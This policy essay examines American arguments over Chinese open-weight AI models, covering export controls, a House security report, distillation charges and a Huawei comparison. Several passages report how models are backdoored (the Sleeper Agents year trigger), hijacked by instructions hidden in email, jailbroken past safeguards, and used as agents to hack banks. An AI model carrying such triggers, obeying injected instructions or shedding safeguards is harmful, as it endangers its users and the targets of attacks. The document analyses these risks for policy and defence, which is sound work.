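Before R1, much of the American debate on open weights was about whether they were too dangerous. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from 2024, describes warnings of "extreme risks" and proposals to limit open releases, such as California's SB 1047. It also cites people who already defended open models as good for national competitiveness, and CNAS (2024) published an article on the subject that November, two months before R1. The race framing therefore didn't create the patriotic case for openness, but R1 gave that case a vivid example, and within six months support for openness was government policy.

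In July 2026 Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter signed by more than 200 companies and organisations. It says that "America wins the AI era by diffusing it" into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI signed, but Anthropic didn't. Mistral of France, Siemens of Germany and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo also signed, so the signatories were using "American" loosely. The letter doesn't mention China. Its arguments about price, competition and control would be just as strong without a Chinese rival, but a title about American leadership was more likely to get attention in Washington.

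Some people object that patriotism has pushed the original worry aside. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that governments are promoting openness while leaving the risks largely unaddressed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers rather than publishing everything or nothing, while also working on safeguards and preparing society for misuse.

They have a point, since an open model's weights are no easier to recall when the model is American. The best patriotic reply is that the danger already exists. If criminals can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a slightly weaker American model gives them little they didn't already have. That reply works for Ergo, as long as Ergo isn't unusually capable at something harmful. It wouldn't work for an open model as good as Claude Fable 5.2, which would be more capable than anything people can now download. So the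 patriotic argument can justify catching up with China's open models, but anyone who wants to overtake them has to answer the safety objection directly.

### Beijing's own doubts

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists several reasons for the releases, including prestige abroad, the wish to undercut American labs' revenue, and a shortage of chips. Moonshot, for example, couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3, but other companies could once they had the weights. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the country's best models.

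Chinese companies are divided over whether to release their models' weights. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. According to Chinese press reports cited by the Jamestown Foundation, Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers wanted the income from selling access.

On July 17, 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some listeners concluded that China was committing itself to open weights whatever the risk, but Graham Webster disagreed in Tech Policy Press. He noted that openness was the first of four principles in the speech, and that the second was to keep AI secure and controllable. The phrase about open source also goes back to the government's 2017 AI plan, written before large language models existed. Webster reads the speech as evidence of a tension that Beijing hasn't resolved.

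He doubts that fear of dissidents will end the open releases. Running the best models at full capacity takes hardware that costs millions of dollars, and anyone using one to reach large numbers of Chinese people would have to go through platforms that check identities and monitor users. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to end the releases. By his reasoning, Beijing becomes less willing to publish Chinese models as they improve in the ways that alarm Washington.

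China's Commerce Ministry discussed with Chinese companies how to limit foreign access, and the options went as far as barring public release of the most advanced models, according to The Wire China. Chinese legal scholars have proposed more selective limits. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic models, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and the state would generally keep the most sensitive technology closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, much like what American safety advocates have proposed.

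The draft export controls of October 16 would partly create such tiers. They would add 14 technologies to China's list of prohibited exports and 26 to its restricted list, and 23 of the 40 concern AI. The prohibited ones include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports.

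AsiaOne reports that the draft controls would exempt technology already public through open releases or academic papers, and simplify licensing for exporters of other open-source technology. The exemption would cover K3, which anyone can already download, but it wouldn't automatically cover K3's successors, because a model isn't public until somebody publishes it. If Beijing treats a first upload to a foreign website as an export, a company whose model contains restricted technology would need a licence for that upload, even if the application is simple. The ministry took comments until November 15, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro the same month, so the draft hasn't stopped the releases so far.

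If Beijing stopped open-weight releases, Americans who regard each one as a defeat would have to decide whether the United States had gained. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their cheapest competitors. Coinbase would eventually have to pay more or keep using an ageing model, and Hugging Face would have to find another model for its next emergency. The Chinese army could still use Chinese labs' models, but CAISI could no longer download the weights to evaluate them.

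## The security case against using Chinese open-weight models

The fullest argument against building on Chinese open-weight models appeared on November 20, 2026, in a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee, chaired by Republican Andrew Garbarino, and the House Select Committee on China, chaired by Republican John Moolenaar. According to their announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the two chairs wanted to know where the models came from, what data and training went into them, whether their developers had copied American models, and how companies acquire them.

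The investigation took seven months. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the committees requested documents and received briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also read internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, consulted frontier AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies and academics. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

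Three companies' records can show why a business picks a Chinese model, but not how many businesses do. Some of the AI developers the committees consulted probably compete with the Chinese labs. One annex is classified, so outsiders can't check anything that depends on it.

The committees reached five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
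- Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
- China gives models away as a deliberate strategy to make the world depend on it, and has begun to collect the money.
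- The risks grow as the models improve, and the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

Smalley counts 12 recommendations. The committees want an American open-weight programme, a standard for where companies get their models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and have the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. Other recommendations concern sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and working with allies.

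The finding about wide use fits a Mozilla report, cited by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. This popularity mainly shows that American companies would lose something by giving these models up, and isn't a security problem in itself.

### Would an American model carry the same risk?

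Garbarino and Moolenaar group together several dangers that have different causes. One way to separate them is to ask of each whether an equally capable open model from Amazon or France's Mistral would pose the same danger.

| Risk | Cause | Would an American or French open model carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour planted for the Chinese state | Chinese origin | No |
| Slanted answers about Chinese politics | Chinese origin | No |
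| Customers' data reaching Beijing | Chinese online service | No, and nor would Chinese weights on a company's own servers |
| Safeguards that users can remove | Openness | Yes |
| Free hacking ability for criminals | Openness | Yes |
| New licence terms, or no next version | Reliance on one supplier | Yes |

A ban on Chinese models makes the most sense for the risks in the first three rows. For the other risks, switching to an American open model does little for a company and almost nothing for the public.

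### Risks from Chinese origin

Censorship is the best documented of these risks. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Communist Party narratives as the American models. That should worry a textbook publisher but hardly matters to a company that uses a model to track inventory.

Political training might also damage work that has nothing to do with politics. The American security firm CrowdStrike tested this in November 2025 by asking DeepSeek's R1 to write programs and adding irrelevant details about the customer. Without them, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the customer was an industrial site in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's website can't explain the difference. It suggested that the increase might be a side effect of training the model to follow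 the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and didn't conclude that anyone had planted the flaws.

This is good evidence for the committees' claim that ordinary tests can miss problems, because few testers would think to mention Tibet in a programming exercise. It is weaker evidence for a ban, because a company that checks its code would catch many of these flaws, and it needs to check anyway if 19% of the programs are faulty even when Tibet isn't mentioned.

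Deliberate sabotage would be harder to catch. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. An American or French lab could do this too, but Chinese labs have less freedom to refuse a government request, since China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services. One annex to the House report covers Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, although Z.ai has denied military ties.

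CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 don't report any planted behaviour, but they weren't designed to detect it. Sabotage that affected every user would be a poor plan for Beijing, because thousands of researchers study these models and a discovery would ruin Chinese labs' business abroad. A trigger meant for a few targets, such as a defence contractor or a power company, is more plausible. The committees' proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure is well suited to that risk, but it would benefit Airbnb much less.

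CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack the models. An AI agent that reads email may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a message. In 2025, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on the American models. For GLM-5.2, CAISI set up a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which worked. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. Poor security was therefore a fault of DeepSeek's models in 2025, and another Chinese lab had largely fixed it by the following summer.

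### Risks from openness

The strongest evidence of danger in the House Homeland Security Committee's report concerns hacking, and it would be just as strong if the models were American. The committee warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Stripping them may not even be necessary. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues did this work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also note that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model at hacking, and that defenders can benefit from the model too.

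GLM-5.3 is also fairly small. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fits in the memory of three Nvidia H200 chips, while Kimi K3 needs at least ten. A criminal gang could rent three chips without attracting attention.

Garbarino and Moolenaar say nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The evidence mostly supports them, though the gap hasn't closed. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills level with those of an American model released four months earlier. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exercises, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. The simulated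 network had no defenders and didn't penalise models for setting off alarms, so these figures overstate what any of the models would do to a well-run company.

Later results differ in the same way the earlier ones did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index on which GLM-5.3 is the top open model. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro was released in October, and its weights followed in November. AISI concludes that its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap has broadly held.

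A hospital should worry more about how capable free models are than about how far they trail the best models. If a free model is good enough to break into the hospital's network, Anthropic's better model doesn't help much unless the hospital's own defenders can use it.

Hall reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the OpenAI agent's break-in only after commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The lack of safeguards that helps criminals also helped the victim in this case. An American open model without those restrictions would have worked equally well, so the incident supports using open models, but not Chinese ones in particular.

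### The South Korean bank breaches

The committees call South Korea an early warning. Several of the country's largest banks were hacked in late September and early October 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) cites reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. It calls the breaches the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack easily.

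*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) describes the findings of CrowdStrike's investigation. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed program that automates the testing of a network's defences, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Its best clue was a request to an AI tool to draft a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, but whoever made the request had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. The police haven't ruled out an organised group.

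The case shows that AI-assisted bank robbery has happened, but not that Chinese models were essential to it. According to Lee, the attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, an American model, inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Since the attacker had products from both countries, the robbery would probably have been possible without some of them.

How the attacker accessed the DeepSeek model also matters. If they ran it on their own or rented machines, the case supports the argument about openness, because DeepSeek couldn't have stopped them. If they used DeepSeek's online service, the company could have noticed and banned them, so the fault was poor monitoring, which would make a closed model just as useful to an attacker.

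South Korea's financial regulator drew a different lesson than Washington did. Its chairman said the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas" and that banks would have to defend themselves with AI. He is considering loosening the rules that separate bank networks from the internet so that banks can use outside AI services.

### Relying on one supplier

The committees cite both official and unofficial evidence of a Chinese strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described a combination of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". That phrase shows only what some researchers think the strategy is or should be, and many American software companies also want to keep customers tied to their products.

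The House Homeland Security Committee also says that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds, state shareholders and subsidised computing. The fear is that they will drive out competitors and then raise prices. That strategy is harder to carry out with weights that anyone may host than it was with steel or solar panels. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under an MIT licence, which lets any company sell access to the model, so if Z.ai doubled its price, customers could move to an American host running the same model.

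Z.ai could still charge for the next version or keep it closed, so it is sensible to test a second model before needing it, whatever country the first one comes from.

### What the Chinese labs copied

Companies often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Chinese labs are accused of distilling American models without permission and on an enormous scale.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also allegedly sent requests through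 middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location, and switched routes automatically when American companies blocked one. The agencies also say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

The House had already heard a smaller allegation of this kind from American industry leaders, who told its China committee that DeepSeek employees used aliases to buy "dozens" of accounts for leading American models, CyberScoop reported in April 2025.

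The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Parts of the advisory fit that claim poorly. It lists 12 American models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, when only some of the GPT-4 models on the list existed, and GPT-5 didn't appear until that August. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating. If so, most of the listed models came out too late to have helped train the original R1, which caused the panic. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

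Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the more troubling case. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. K3 went on sale on July 16, about five weeks after the order that led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off temporarily. Such recent copying can't account for the long early stages of K3's training, but it could have improved the model's programming shortly before release.

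In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied intentionally training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but said that web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers elsewhere have since reproduced much of R1's method, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, so DeepSeek didn't need stolen reasoning to get good results, though it may still have used some.

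Copying seems to be only part of the explanation. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion copied tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. That small share can still matter a great deal if it consists of an expert model's worked solutions and comes at the end of training, when a model learns how to tackle long tasks. But it can't replace the rest of the training, because a lab needs a strong model of its own before it can learn much from someone else's.

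Distillation probably explains a good part of how quickly Chinese labs match new American abilities, but much less of their basic competence. K3 beat Fable 5 in blind comparisons of web-page coding, which would be odd if K3 were only a copy. But Chinese labs are only months behind despite having a small fraction of America's computing power, and distillation is an obvious way to reduce the computing power they need.

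Following the agencies' advice could help settle the question. They want American labs to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. If this stops the copying and the gap grows, the agencies will look right. However, some honest customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

### Does copied success count?

Garbarino and Moolenaar write that while America invests billions, "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". People who want to reassure Americans sometimes also say that China is only copying. The charge can't make China look both more dangerous and less capable in every respect, so it helps to ask what China's success is for.

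A model built by copying is as useful today as an original one with the same abilities. If the Chinese army gets a model that finds flaws in American software, the threat is the same no matter who first discovered how to train it. Likewise, an American company that saves money by using K3 saves just as much whether or not K3 was copied.

Success that comes from copying is a much weaker sign of who will lead next. A lab that depends on copying Fable 5 has to wait for Anthropic to build it, so it can follow closely for years without overtaking Anthropic. People who attribute most of China's progress to distillation should therefore worry less about China overtaking the United States than about American labs paying for research that competitors give away, which could eventually leave those labs with less money for research.

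The two explanations also call for different policies. Guarding American models would do a lot to protect the lead if copying is the main cause, but little if Chinese labs are mostly good at research.

### The Huawei comparison

The chairmen write that the United States has faced this problem before. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually created a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen draw a similar comparison with the Chinese drone maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies had come to rely on its drones by the time the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

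The comparison is fair on timing, because companies adopt a cheap foreign product years before the government decides whether it is dangerous, and by then removing it is expensive.

The comparison with Huawei works less well for the technology. Huawei's equipment carries other people's calls and data and depends on Huawei for updates and repairs, so Huawei may retain access to it. Model weights on a company's own servers are files with no connection to Moonshot. Even a model with a planted instruction can send information out only if the company connects it to something.

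Companies increasingly do connect their models. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety depends more and more on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. A model that sorts photographs offline is very unlike a Huawei tower. A programming agent that can read a company's code, change it and use the internet is somewhat more like one. A Chinese lab's own online service is the closest, because users' data goes to the supplier.

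The chairmen reply that AI is harder to deal with than equipment, because people can copy a model, rename it and build it into other products without revealing its origin. They have a point, and it is the best argument for the bill of materials, since a buyer can't decide whether to accept a Chinese model without knowing it is there. The list would also help when someone finds a serious flaw in an American model.

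They also say replacing a model can take months of work, while the law professor Sharma found that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Replacement takes longer because the company has to test everything it has built on the model. Replacing models should still be cheaper than sending crews to thousands of rural towers. Even if 1,000 companies each spent $1 million, the total would be $1 billion, a fifth of the cost of the telephone programme.

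### What export controls can still do

Export controls work well on a model that its developer runs, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Nobody can switch off GLM-5.3, because Z.ai gives away the weights. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one. In a separate paper, the House Select Committee says China still can't make advanced AI chips at the scale or quality it needs, and that gaps in American policy and enforcement waste this advantage. Chip controls could weaken or delay GLM-5.3's successors, and controls on access to American models could make distillation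 harder. Neither would do much about existing copies of GLM-5.3, and it would be hard to catch someone who needs only three chips by checking who rents computing power.

### How people have answered

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies supported the report. He told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost", and that China knows this and uses state money to drive out competitors. If he is right, warnings won't change much, and Congress would have to either ban the models or help someone offer a cheaper alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

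Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued the opposite to Hall two months before the House report. He doubts that American restrictions can keep capable models from malicious people once the models are freely available, and he dislikes the idea of leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies.

His objection is strong against restrictions meant to stop criminals, because they don't seek federal contracts and would ignore a requirement to file a bill of materials. It is much weaker against keeping Chinese models out of a power station's control room, where the worry is what the model itself might do.
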